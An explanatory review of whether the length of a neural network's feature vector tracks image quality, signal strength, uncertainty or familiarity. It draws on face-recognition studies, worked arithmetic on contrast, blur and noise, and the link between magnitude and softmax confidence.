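# Feature magnitude as an image-quality signal in neural networks

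## What feature magnitude is and what it might measure

A neural network that recognises images converts each image into a list of numbers, called the feature vector or embedding, just before its final decision or comparison. The vector's magnitude, or norm, is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Magnitude often falls when blur, noise or low contrast degrades the image, and some face-recognition systems use it as a quality score. Busch (2026), in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, reports that the open-source reference software for the international face-quality standard takes its overall score from MagFace, a network trained to tie magnitude to quality.

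The meaning of the length is less settled. A short vector could mean that the image activated the network only weakly, that the image leaves the person's identity uncertain, or that the training data contained few such images.

### From photograph to feature vector

In *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) use a network called Face-Resnet to turn a portrait into a feature vector. Software first finds the face, aligns it and crops it to 128 by 128 pixels. The crop then passes through 27 convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the layer before. A further layer condenses the result into the 512 numbers that make up the feature vector.

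During training, the network has one more layer, which uses the feature vector to compute a score, called a logit, for each person in the training data (13,403 people in the smaller of the two sets that Ranjan and his co-authors used). The layer has 512 weights and a constant for each person. To compute a person's logit, it multiplies each entry of the feature vector by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds the constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Training raises the probability of the correct person. If we ignore the constants, lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor.

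The top layer can't identify travellers at a border gate, because they were not in the training data. Instead, the system computes a feature vector for each of two photographs and takes the vectors' cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It declares a match if the similarity is above some threshold. Each vector also has a magnitude, or length, but cosine similarity ignores it.

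As an invented example, suppose the network produced two numbers instead of 512, and a good portrait gave (6, 8). The magnitude is √(36 + 64) = 10, and the direction, meaning the vector divided by its magnitude, is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a dimmed copy of the portrait gave (1.5, 2). Its magnitude is 2.5, but its direction is still (0.6, 0.8), so its cosine similarity to the original is 1. If a blurred copy gave (2, 1.5), its magnitude would also be 2.5, but its direction would be (0.8, 0.6) and its cosine similarity to the original would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Both copies have a quarter of the original magnitude, but only the blurred copy has a different direction, so magnitude alone doesn't show whether the direction has changed.

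### Quality, signal and uncertainty

Perceptual quality is how clear and faithful an image looks, according to people or to a formula designed to match their judgements. In *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026), participants scored surveillance images one at a time for noise, sharpness, colourfulness, contrast, fidelity and overall quality. People can give these scores without recognising the person in the image.

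ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality* (2023) defines biometric utility as the "degree to which a biometric sample supports biometric recognition performance". It lists error rates as indications of utility, including the false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to match two samples from the same person. Utility depends partly on the face itself (one of the standard's examples is a droopy eyelid) and partly on how well the image represents that face.

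Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) expect the two kinds of quality to overlap, but they report in *Face Image Quality Assessment* that general image-quality algorithms have performed poorly when applied directly to faces. Their survey also describes a "quality paradox". A quality algorithm receives a single image, but the utility of that image can be measured only by comparing it with other images, which the algorithm never sees. Utility can also vary between recognition systems.

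Signal strength measures how strongly an input drives the network's units, without accounting for noise in the input. A strong signal may not be informative, because grain can excite an edge filter just as an eyebrow can.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the image does not contain enough information to determine the answer. *JUCAL* (2026) attributes it to randomness in the data or overlap between classes, and notes that more examples of the same kind will not reduce it, although taking other kinds of measurements can. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the network has learned too little about the kind of input it is given, and it should shrink with more training data.

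This split is a working vocabulary, and its terms are not settled. *Position* (2025), a critical review of them, considers a case in which only two models remain plausible, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible. Others define it by how well the training data support the prediction, which is probably the most relevant sense for feature magnitude. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two-way split is too simple to cover all the quantities researchers want from it. They define uncertainty as the loss a person expects even after choosing the best action given their beliefs. This is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is a logarithmic loss on stated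 probabilities. In both cases uncertainty concerns a particular question, so a person can be sure that a photograph shows a face but unsure whose face it is.

Softmax confidence is the highest class probability the network outputs. It is the network's estimate of how likely its predicted class is to be correct, and that estimate can be badly wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues list equating a model's own uncertainty with its accuracy as one of the field's confusions.

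### Four test images

Four images show how these notions differ: a dim but clean face, a sharp profile view, a heavily blurred face, and a sharp picture of an object unlike anything in the training data, such as a seashell shown to a face network. The entries below follow from the definitions, not from measurements.

| | Dim, clean face | Sharp profile | Heavily blurred face | Sharp unfamiliar object |
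|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual quality | Mixed: poor contrast, little noise | High | Low | High |
| Biometric utility | Often still high | Depends on the other photograph | Low | None |
| Signal strength | Low | High | Low in fine detail | Possibly high |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Low | Moderate | High | Unclear: "whose face?" has no answer |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Low if training included dim faces | High if training included few profiles | Depends on training | High |

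A dim image of a face is the clearest example of signal strength dropping while uncertainty about identity barely changes. If dimming only scales down the pixel values, it preserves the pattern of light and dark, so the face is about as identifiable as before, at least until rounding to whole grey levels erases detail.

The quality paradox applies to the profile. The picture may be excellent for matching against another profile from the same side but poor against a frontal passport photograph, so no single utility score can be right for both comparisons. Half the face is also out of view, which adds some aleatoric uncertainty however sharp the rest is.

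A blurred photograph could match many different people. More training photographs will not recover the lost detail, but a second, sharper picture of the same person would. *JUCAL* refers to this kind of additional measurement.

The table has no row for softmax confidence because the definitions do not determine its value, so one has to run the network to find it. For the seashell, softmax must divide all the probability among the people in the training data, with no option for "none of these", so it could give one of them a high probability.

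### How face-recognition researchers noticed the effect

*Web-Scale Training for Face Identification* (2015), an early report from Facebook's researchers, describes a link between the norm of a network's representation and its ability to tell people apart in a new domain.

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, noticed the effect while studying how much information about the original photograph survives in the feature vector. Using features from two face-recognition networks, simple linear classifiers estimated how far the head was turned to within about nine degrees, and distinguished still photographs from video frames 87% of the time for one network and 93% for the other. When the researchers plotted all 24,502 images of their 500 people on a two-dimensional map, the images near the middle looked very poor. They then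 ranked the images by distance from the origin in the full feature space, which is the same as feature magnitude. The 129 nearest images, about half a percent of the total, showed extreme views, heavy occlusion, blur, distortion, or no identifiable face at all. Samples from the 20th, 50th and 90th percentiles of distance looked progressively better.

Parde and colleagues judged this by eye. They published arrays of sample faces but no quality ratings, so their phrase that quality "seems to increase" with distance fits the evidence better than the "monotonically" in their abstract. They speculated that strong feature values reflect robust information about identity, and suggested using distance from the origin to screen out bad pictures. The bad pictures near the origin included extreme views as well as blurred faces, even though an extreme view can be perfectly sharp.

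In the same study, up to 55% of one network's 320 features differed reliably between frontal and profile pictures for some people, but only 2.5% did for George W. Bush. The network was also much better at verifying the seven people whose features changed least with viewpoint. The effect of a profile image therefore depends partly on the person in it.

A year later, Ranjan and colleagues linked magnitude to recognition errors. They used a Face-Resnet trained with ordinary softmax and IJB-A, a benchmark of faces in difficult conditions that groups each person's pictures into templates. They sorted the templates into magnitude bands of below 90, 90 to 150, and above 150, cut-offs that apply only to this network. They then tested verification on every pairing of bands. Performance was worst by a wide margin when both templates had low magnitude, and best when both had high magnitude.

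They attributed this to softmax loss, the quantity that ordinary training minimises. A network can lower this loss by lengthening the vectors of easy examples while ignoring the rare hard ones. They considered this a defect and forced every feature vector to the same length during training. With the smaller training set and the best fixed length they tried, the share of genuine pairs accepted on IJB-A rose from 55.3% to 74.4% at a setting that accepts one impostor pair in 10,000. Test comparisons ignored magnitude both with and without this constraint, so the gain came from better vector directions.

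Pooling may have affected the results of the band experiment. A template can hold many pictures, and for their IJB-A results Ranjan and colleagues pooled each template's vectors into one. Averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, (6, 8) and (8, −6) are each 10 long, but their average, (7, 1), is only about 7.1 long. If Ranjan and colleagues measured length after such pooling, some of the low-magnitude templates may have been short because their pictures' vectors pointed in different directions, not because each picture was poor.

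Both studies also used "quality" without separating how a picture looks from how useful it is. *FunFace* (2026) shows why the distinction matters by plotting magnitudes from AdaFace, a more recent face-recognition network, against utility scores from three other algorithms. Images with a high magnitude could have almost any estimated utility. The utility scores are estimates, not observed matching errors, but the pattern was similar for all three algorithms.

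### Three readings of a short vector

Under the signal-strength interpretation, magnitude measures how strongly the image activates the network. The dim, clean face should then have a short vector and the sharp profile a long one. The seashell might also have a long vector, and adding noise to an image might even lengthen its vector.

If magnitude instead tracks uncertainty about the answer, the dim face's feature vector should keep most of its length, since the face's identity is not in doubt, while the blurred face's vector should become much shorter. Noise should shorten vectors whenever it hides the face. Anyone who defends this reading also has to specify which question the uncertainty is about, because a vector's length alone doesn't define the possible answers.

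If magnitude measures familiarity, it depends on what the network trained on. Profile faces would have short vectors if the training data were mostly frontal, as Ranjan and colleagues say the usual face datasets are. The seashell would have a short vector too. Training the network on many blurred faces should make the vectors for such faces longer. Ranjan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they don't separate faces that are easy from faces that are common, and a face can be one without being the other.

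These readings can all be partly true, and the most common test image, a heavily blurred face, doesn't distinguish between them. Such a face has a weak signal in its fine detail, is hard to identify, and is rare in most training sets, so a short vector is consistent with every reading. The dim face and the seashell are much better tests for telling them apart.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the dispute. Mathematical analysis can establish how magnitude affects a network's probabilities and whether training increases or decreases it, but not which photographs will end up with long vectors. Controlled degradation changes contrast, blur or noise while keeping the person and pose fixed, so it can reveal cases where signal strength and uncertainty move in opposite directions. Testing familiarity directly requires changing the training data and retraining. Statistical models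 that treat an embedding as a probability distribution specify how length would have to behave to count as uncertainty, which experimenters can then check. Benchmarks show whether discarding images with short vectors reduces recognition errors, but a reduction is compatible with any of the three readings.

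## Controlled experiments with contrast, blur and noise

If an experimenter changes only one property of a photograph, any difference in its feature vector comes from that change. The simplest change is to multiply every pixel by the same number. The effect follows from the network's arithmetic and depends on whether the network has bias terms and what normalisation it uses.

### Multiplying every pixel by one factor

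Take a network that alternates two operations. One multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. (A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which the same few weights recur at every position.) The other, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. Now replace the image x with αx, where α is a positive number. Matrix multiplication is linear, so W(αx) = αWx. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). The first layer's output is therefore α times its old value, and each later layer passes the factor on, so for the whole network

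f(αx) = αf(x).

The magnitude scales by α and the direction stays the same, as in the invented example where dimming a portrait changed its vector from (6, 8) to (1.5, 2).

*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) shows layer by layer that multiplying the input of a network without bias terms by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. This holds for pooling layers, which take the maximum or average of neighbouring values, and for skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The researchers then trained networks with and without biases on four image collections and multiplied the test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, a 50-layer network without biases classified 73.82% of the images correctly at every factor. The version with biases started at 75.37%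 but fell to 47.27% at a factor of 0.1 and to 0.10%, chance level, at 0.001.

Geng and colleagues reported accuracy but not feature lengths, which the equation determines for the bias-free network. At the smallest factor, each vector is one ten-thousandth of its original length, but the network's accuracy is exactly the same. A short vector in such a network may therefore mean only that the picture is dark.

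A bias term is a constant that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. If an image x is scaled in brightness by α and the same units stay active, a network with biases computes f(αx) = αAx + c, where A combines the weights of all the layers and c collects the contributions of the biases. Dimming the image shrinks only the first term. Suppose Ax is (6, 8) and c is (6, −3). At full brightness the feature vector is (12, 5), with length 13. At a quarter of the brightness it is (7.5, −1), with length about 7.6 rather than 3.25, a quarter of the original length, and its cosine similarity to the original is 0.86. For a completely black image only c remains, with length 6.7. With a different c, dimming could lengthen the vector.

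Real networks have a sizeable c. When Geng and colleagues gave an all-black image to several standard classifiers, the classifiers strongly favoured particular classes, while bias-free networks gave every class the same probability. After training on dimmed copies, the networks with biases roughly matched the bias-free ones at factors between 0.25 and 0.01, but they still failed at 0.001 and below.

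### How normalisation changes the result

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, and the common kinds treat a dim image quite differently.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each feature z using a mean m and a variance v. During training, m and v come from the current batch of images. Afterwards the network uses stored values, so for a test image the layer computes γ(z − m)/√(v + ε) + β, where everything except z is fixed. (Training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The layer applies the same multiplication and addition to every image, so it doesn't restore the strength of a dim image, and the added constant acts as another bias. Geng and colleagues therefore had to omit batch normalisation to keep their equation exact.

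Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has mean 4 and variance 5, so it becomes about (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Halving the vector to (0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5) halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is the same. Layer normalisation therefore removes any positive factor that multiplies the whole vector, unless the variance is so small that ε, the constant added to it for numerical stability, matters.

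The same arithmetic nearly fixes the length of the output. The normalised entries have mean 0 and variance v/(v + ε), which is close to 1, so for d entries the squared length is close to d. A vector of 768 numbers therefore has a length of about √768 ≈ 27.7, whatever the picture. The layer then multiplies each entry by its own γ and adds its own β, so the length can vary a little, but this variation depends on the vector's direction and not on how strongly the image activated the earlier layers. The usefulness of magnitude as a quality signal therefore depends on where in the network it is measured.

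Some software standardises each image by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. A uniformly dimmed copy then becomes identical to the original before it enters the network, so both produce the same feature vector. More often, the software uses a mean and standard deviation computed once for a whole dataset. The fingermark-recognition network described in *AFID* (Oblak, Haraksim and Peer, 2026) uses a mean of 0.709 and a standard deviation of 0.256. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, black becomes −2.8 and white becomes 1.1, so darkening a print moves most of its pixels further from zero and increases the magnitude of the input.

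Oblak and colleagues trained a fingerprint network with the loss from MagFace, which ties magnitude to quality, but blank or background images could still get vectors as long as those of good prints. The original training set had no such images because every picture had to come from a known finger. The researchers then added uniform grey images, fingermark images without visible ridges, and synthetic pictures of everyday objects, along with a penalty that pulled the vectors of these images towards length 5, below the lower bound of 10 for real prints.

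### Lowering contrast towards grey

Lowering contrast usually means moving every pixel towards mid-grey, not towards black. In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018) did this to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at eleven contrast levels, from 100% to 1%. Their formula multiplies each pixel by the contrast level and adds a constant that keeps mid-grey unchanged, so it matches the pure scaling above only if the network's input is centred on mid-grey.

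Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested eight networks. Inception-V3 kept most of its accuracy down to 15% contrast and three VGG networks did so down to about 40%, while AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets lost accuracy quickly. To find out why, the researchers recorded which filter responded most strongly at each position in the first five convolutional layers, and how often that filter remained the strongest when contrast changed. In Inception-V3, it did so at 61% of positions in the third layer and 98% in the fifth. They concluded that an early layer absorbs the change in contrast before it reaches later layers.

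Their measure can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. If all the responses in a layer shrink by the same factor, the strongest filter is still the strongest. The 98% is therefore compatible with later features either no longer depending on contrast or all becoming much weaker. Measuring feature lengths would have distinguished the two.

### Why blur and noise are different from dimming

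Many filters in the early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the next responds to the sharp edge 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 with 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. Blurring the edge by replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's gives 0, 0, 2, 6, 8, 8, and the responses become 0, 2, 4, 2, 0. The length of the response vector falls from 8 to about 4.9. If the filter also has a bias of −5, the sharp edge still produces a response of 3, but ReLU sets every response to the blurred edge to zero. The same blur reduces the response to fine stripes even more, since it turns 0, 8, 0, 8 into uniform grey.

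*Graded Convolutional Networks* (Shaska, 2026) gives an exact account of how blur and contrast differ for one kind of feature. It describes each point of an image by the slope, curvature and third-order change of the brightness after slight smoothing. Lowering contrast by a factor c multiplies all these derivatives by c. Gaussian blur makes them equal to the derivatives of the sharp image under heavier smoothing. When a network scales the derivatives by the smoothing width it assumes, blur also multiplies those of order k by μᵏ, where μ = √(s/(s + b)), s is the variance of the smoothing and b is the variance of the blur. If b equals s, the factors are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, so finer structure shrinks more. Dividing the vector of derivatives by its magnitude cancels c but can't cancel the blur factors, because they differ between orders.

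Shaska trained small networks on 10,000 sharp handwritten digits and tested them on blurred ones. With scaled derivatives of unit length as input, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 66.2% under a two-pixel blur. An otherwise identical network, which normalised each derivative order in a way that cancels μᵏ, fell only from 96.0% to 88.4%. Blur also reduced the digits' peak brightness, which Shaska restored in the main test (by a median factor of 1.66 at two pixels). Without this correction, the first network scored 64.7% and the second 88.5% in a single training run, so lost contrast explains little of the gap. These networks use fixed derivative filters, and Shaska measured accuracy, not the length of learned embeddings. But the first network lost 30 points even though its input carried no length information, so much of the damage from blur can be in direction.

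Unlike blur and reduced contrast, noise adds energy to the image. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of n pixels adds nσ² to the squared length of the input on average, so early filters often respond more strongly. Two things later in the network can reverse this increase. Averaging over positions cancels much of the noise, but not all of it, because ReLU discards the negative responses that would offset the positive ones. Later weight matrices also tend to amplify only a few directions. A noise vector spread evenly over 512 dimensions has only about 2% of its squared length in any ten of them, whereas the features of a familiar image may lie mostly in the ten that the next layer amplifies.

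### Feature length layer by layer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) measured this effect inside trained networks. They trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the 20-layer ResNet20 on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They then tested the first on digits rotated by increasing angles and the second on photographs with increasing amounts of noise. Neither rotation nor noise had been part of the training.

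The experiments measured ‖Wφ‖², the squared length of a layer's features φ after multiplication by the next weight matrix W, at several layers. Its average over the altered images was divided by its average over ordinary ones, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In the later layers, the ratio fell consistently as rotation or noise increased, and it fell further the deeper the layer.

To explain the fall, Kang and colleagues measured what share of the features' squared length lay along the top singular vectors of W, the input directions that W amplifies most. That share also fell as the images became less like the training data, so multiplying by W preserved less of each feature vector.

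Rotating a digit leaves the amount of ink unchanged, and adding noise to a photograph increases its energy. Since neither change weakens the input, the later features must have shrunk because the patterns in the image no longer matched the ones the weights amplify. People can still read most rotated digits, apart from confusions such as 6 and 9, so the shrinkage under rotation seems to come more from unfamiliarity than from missing information.

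As the features shrink, the network's biases make up more of its output. Kang and colleagues set the input to a late layer to zero, so that the remaining layers computed an output from their biases alone. This output was close to the best prediction possible without using the image, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. Across eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, predictions moved closer to this solution as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data.

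This result and the lopsided probabilities that Geng and colleagues got from a black image can both hold, because the signal was missing at different stages. A black image passes through every layer, with every bias added along the way, while Kang and colleagues removed the signal only near the end of the network.

A classifier's drift towards even probabilities could just mean that all its outputs are getting smaller. Kang and colleagues ruled this out with regression networks that predict a number and a variance. The best constant prediction has a large variance because it must cover the whole training set, and the predicted variance did rise as the inputs shifted. In another task, the network predicted the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every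 class and 0 for declining. As noise increased, predictions moved towards those values and the system declined more often. The class predictions were therefore moving towards a number far from zero, even though the network's internal features may have been shrinking.

Their mathematical analysis covers the simpler case of ReLU networks with idealised training and no biases, except for one added at the last layer in part of the analysis. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix ends up responding mainly to a single direction. Features of the training images must have large magnitudes for the network to fit its labels. Features that miss the favoured direction at any layer produce a very small final output, but the theorem doesn't establish which photographs will have such features.

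In two cases, altering an image lengthened its features instead of shortening them. Kang and colleagues made adversarial digits by adding small changes calculated to mislead the classifier, and these produced longer features than the originals at every layer. The changes may push the image towards directions that the weights amplify. In networks trained to estimate age from faces, Gaussian blur shortened an internal feature vector, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lengthened it. The age estimates also rose as noise increased. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise counted as evidence of age and strengthened the features even though it degraded the photograph.

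They also trained versions of the MNIST network, and of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with no normalisation, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The trends were similar in all versions, and in a 50-layer network tested on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The results with layer normalisation are compatible with the constant length derived above, because ‖Wφ‖² measures length after the next multiplication, and a vector of fixed length still gives a short product if it points away from the main directions of W.

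### Missing and deformed parts of a face

A face's feature vector can become shorter when part of the face is out of view, even if the picture is sharp. In *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition*, Yu and Wei (2024) built a network that computes one feature vector from the whole face and another from local regions. They measured how three kinds of change affect the length of each vector.

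The first test used photographs of heads turned by 0 to 90 degrees. The global vector shortened almost linearly as the angle increased. The local vector stayed about the same length up to 45 degrees, dropped sharply between 45 and 60, where nearly half the face disappears, and then levelled off. For angles up to 45 degrees, the correlation between angle and length was −0.441 for the global vector and 0.028 for the local one.

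Facial expressions had the opposite effect. Yu and Wei ranked neutral, contemptuous, disgusted and angry faces by the number of muscle movements in each expression, and used this rank as the degree of deformation. The rank had a correlation of −0.43 with the length of the local vector but only 0.03 with the length of the global vector. The ranking is crude because one strong movement can deform a face more than several slight ones.

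The third test added motion blur to frontal portraits, at lengths of 0, 6, 12 and 18 pixels. Both vectors shortened as blur increased, with correlations of −0.456 for the local vector and −0.584 for the global one. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the amount of blur accounts for only about a third of the variation in the global vector's length, even though the portraits were all frontal and had the same lighting.

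The head-turning result counts against the simplest signal-strength interpretation, under which a sharp photograph of a face in profile should have a long vector. It is compatible with both the uncertainty and the familiarity interpretations. The two vectors also show that the same photograph can have a short vector in one part of a network and a normal one in another, so vector length can't be a property of the image alone.

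Covering a face gives a similar result, with one exception. *Fun Selfie Filters in Face Recognition* (2022) tested how digital decorations affect MagFace, whose quality score is a rescaled feature magnitude. The mean score fell from 0.705 without a filter to 0.592, 0.576 and 0.556 as the filters covered more of the face. Scores for the heaviest filters varied widely, mainly because a joker mask scored fairly high despite hiding much of the face. The mask emphasises certain facial features, which may activate the network strongly.

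### Corruption also changes direction

Corruption can change a feature vector's direction as well as its magnitude. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the feature vectors that ViT-Base, a vision transformer, produced for 50,000 clean ImageNet pictures with those it produced for the same pictures under severe Gaussian noise. The average cosine similarity was −0.44, so a typical noisy vector pointed more than 90 degrees away from its clean counterpart. The average absolute difference in length was 4.33, which doesn't show whether noise made the vectors longer or shorter.

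Much of the change was common to all the images. Subtracting the average noisy vector from each noisy vector raised the cosine similarity to 0.49 and reduced the difference in length to 3.64. The change was also concentrated in a few dimensions. When Murphy and colleagues lowered contrast instead of adding noise, the dimension that changed most was one of a group of fewer than 20, out of 768, for 95% of the images.

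*Mint* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's image vectors have length 1 by construction, so their magnitude can't reflect image quality. Across 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the vectors of different pictures became more alike as severity increased, both within and between classes, and accuracy fell as they did.

A shared shift and growing similarity would result if the image-dependent part of the vector weakened and a constant part dominated, as in αAx + c. Neither study tested that explanation directly, and corruption could also shift all the vectors in the same direction by adding a common pattern.

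### Energy and information change together

Experiments with synthetic blur and noise show that degradation causes feature length to change, because the two versions of each picture differ only in the degradation. The evidence from turned heads and expressions is a little weaker because those comparisons use separate photographs. The reason the length changes is harder to establish, since most corruptions alter both the energy of the input (how far its pixels vary around their mean) and the information it contains about the answer. The energy and information columns below follow from how each alteration works.

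| Alteration | Input energy | Information about the answer | Effect on feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling all pixels, without rounding | Falls | Unchanged | Falls in proportion in bias-free networks, by the derivation Geng and colleagues give |
| Blur | Falls | Falls | Falls in the face networks of Kang and colleagues and of Yu and Wei |
| Added noise | Rises | Falls | Falls in later layers on CIFAR-10 (Kang and colleagues) |
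| Impulse noise | Rises | Falls | Rises in age-estimation networks (Kang and colleagues) |
| Rotating a digit | Nearly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Falls in later layers on MNIST (Kang and colleagues) |

Blur lowers both energy and information, so it can't show which of them feature length follows. The noise and rotation results show that length can fall without any loss of input energy. Scaling the input pixels of a bias-free network shows that length can also fall without any loss of information, and impulse noise shows that it can rise as information is lost. Neither input energy alone nor information alone explains all five rows. The rows do fit the interpretation that length reflects how strongly the image excites the patterns a network has learned, but this interpretation could fit almost any result unless researchers measure those patterns separately, as Kang and colleagues did with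 the main directions of W.

Changing contrast alone should be a sharper test in ordinary networks, but none of these studies plots feature magnitude against contrast. Geng et al. and Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner measured accuracy and the strongest filters, and Murphy et al. report magnitude differences only for noise. The result would probably vary between networks because of biases and normalisation, and the magnitude of at least one self-supervised encoder does not register mild changes in contrast and blur.

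A test that scales down contrast would also need care with rounding. If the software stores whole numbers, an image with 256 grey levels has only about three left at 1% contrast, so detail is lost. Photographing a face in poor light does more than scale the image, because the light from the face falls while some of the camera's noise stays the same. To separate energy from information in realistic pictures, experimenters need images that match on one and differ on the other.

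## How magnitude sets logit scale and softmax confidence

A corruption that shortens a feature vector can also change the confidence of a classifier that uses the vector. The last layer multiplies the vector by the weights for each class, so the effects of length and direction can be separated algebraically.

### Splitting a logit into length and angle

Let f be the feature vector, and let w_k and b_k be the last layer's weights and bias for class k. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing gives their dot product, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Therefore

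logit k = ‖w_k‖ ‖f‖ cos θ_k + b_k,

where ‖·‖ means length and θ_k is the angle between f and w_k. The magnitude ‖f‖ is the same for every class, while the angles differ. Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, interpret the directional part as the image's agreement with each class and the magnitude as related to the network's overall confidence.

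Suppose a classifier has three classes, weight vectors of length 1 and no biases, and an image's feature vector has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 with the three weight vectors. At magnitude 10 the logits are 8, 3 and 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or about 0.99. At magnitude 5 it is about 0.90, and at magnitude 2 about 0.62. The first class has the highest probability at any magnitude above zero, and at zero all three classes have a probability of one third.

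Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying every logit by the same positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same. They also prove that if the number is greater than 1, the top softmax probability can't fall, because the gaps between the top logit and the others widen or stay at zero.

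Many methods adjust confidence by dividing all the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Without biases, magnitude acts as an inverse temperature, so halving ‖f‖ has the same effect as doubling T. In ordinary temperature scaling, engineers use held-out images to choose one T for all images after training, whereas magnitude gives each image its own temperature.

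Low confidence can also come from direction. If the cosines were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1, a vector of length 10 would give a top probability of 0.62, the same as the short vector above. The image would activate the network strongly but fit two classes about equally well. Magnitude doesn't measure this ambiguity, because it doesn't depend on which classes the image fits. *FedLAS* (2026), which measures magnitude as the sum of the absolute feature values, calls it a class-agnostic indicator of confidence.

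Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that the length of the logit vector was roughly proportional to feature magnitude in two ResNets across four datasets. This is not mathematically guaranteed, because a vector of 512 features in a ten-class network can have a component at right angles to all ten weight vectors, which adds to the magnitude but not to any logit.

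### When biases change the winner

With biases, class i beats class j when

‖f‖ (‖w_i‖ cos θ_i − ‖w_j‖ cos θ_j) > b_j − b_i.

The left side shrinks as the magnitude shrinks, but the right side stays fixed. Suppose the second class in the example has a bias of 1.5 and the others have none.

| Magnitude | Top probability without biases | Logits with the bias | Top probability with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
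| 10 | 0.99 (class 1) | 8, 4.5, 1 | 0.97 (class 1) |
| 5 | 0.90 (class 1) | 4, 3, 0.5 | 0.72 (class 1) |
| 2 | 0.62 (class 1) | 1.6, 2.1, 0.2 | 0.57 (class 2) |
| 0 | 0.33 (tie) | 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.69 (class 2) |

The predicted class changes at magnitude 3, where the top probability is only 0.47. Below magnitude 3, confidence rises again as the vector shrinks, because the bias increasingly determines the prediction. The same arithmetic explains the drift towards a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues observed.

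Trained classifiers seldom have last-layer biases large enough for feature magnitude to have much effect on the predicted class. In *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, Park, Kim and Lee (2024) moved the feature vectors of correctly classified images to the origin in 100 equal steps. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the predicted class first changed at step 99.8 on average, when almost none of the vector's length was left. The average was above 98 for every combination of four networks and three datasets except DeiT-T, a small transformer, on ImageNet, where it was 90.

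Removing the last-layer biases changed between 0.03% and 0.84% of correct ImageNet predictions in an average class, depending on the network and its training, though in one class of one network it changed 29%. A corruption that halved or quartered the length of a feature vector without changing its direction would therefore rarely change the predicted class.

Biases in earlier layers are another matter, because they can change the direction of f before it reaches the last layer.

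### Certainty from a scaled-up input

Multiplying an input by a large constant can make a classifier assign almost all its probability to one class, even if the input contains nothing recognisable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens for almost every input to a ReLU classifier.

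Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Now multiply an image x by a growing factor α. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so αx eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region the logits have the form

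logit k = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k holds the region's weights for class k and a_k is its constant. As α grows, the differences between the first terms grow in proportion, while the constants stay the same. One class therefore pulls ahead of all the others, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which Hein and his co-authors consider a very mild condition. It covers convolutions, skip connections and pooling, but not layer normalisation.

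A fixed temperature only increases the scaling factor needed to reach a given confidence. The architecture matters more than the temperature. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from stored examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data.

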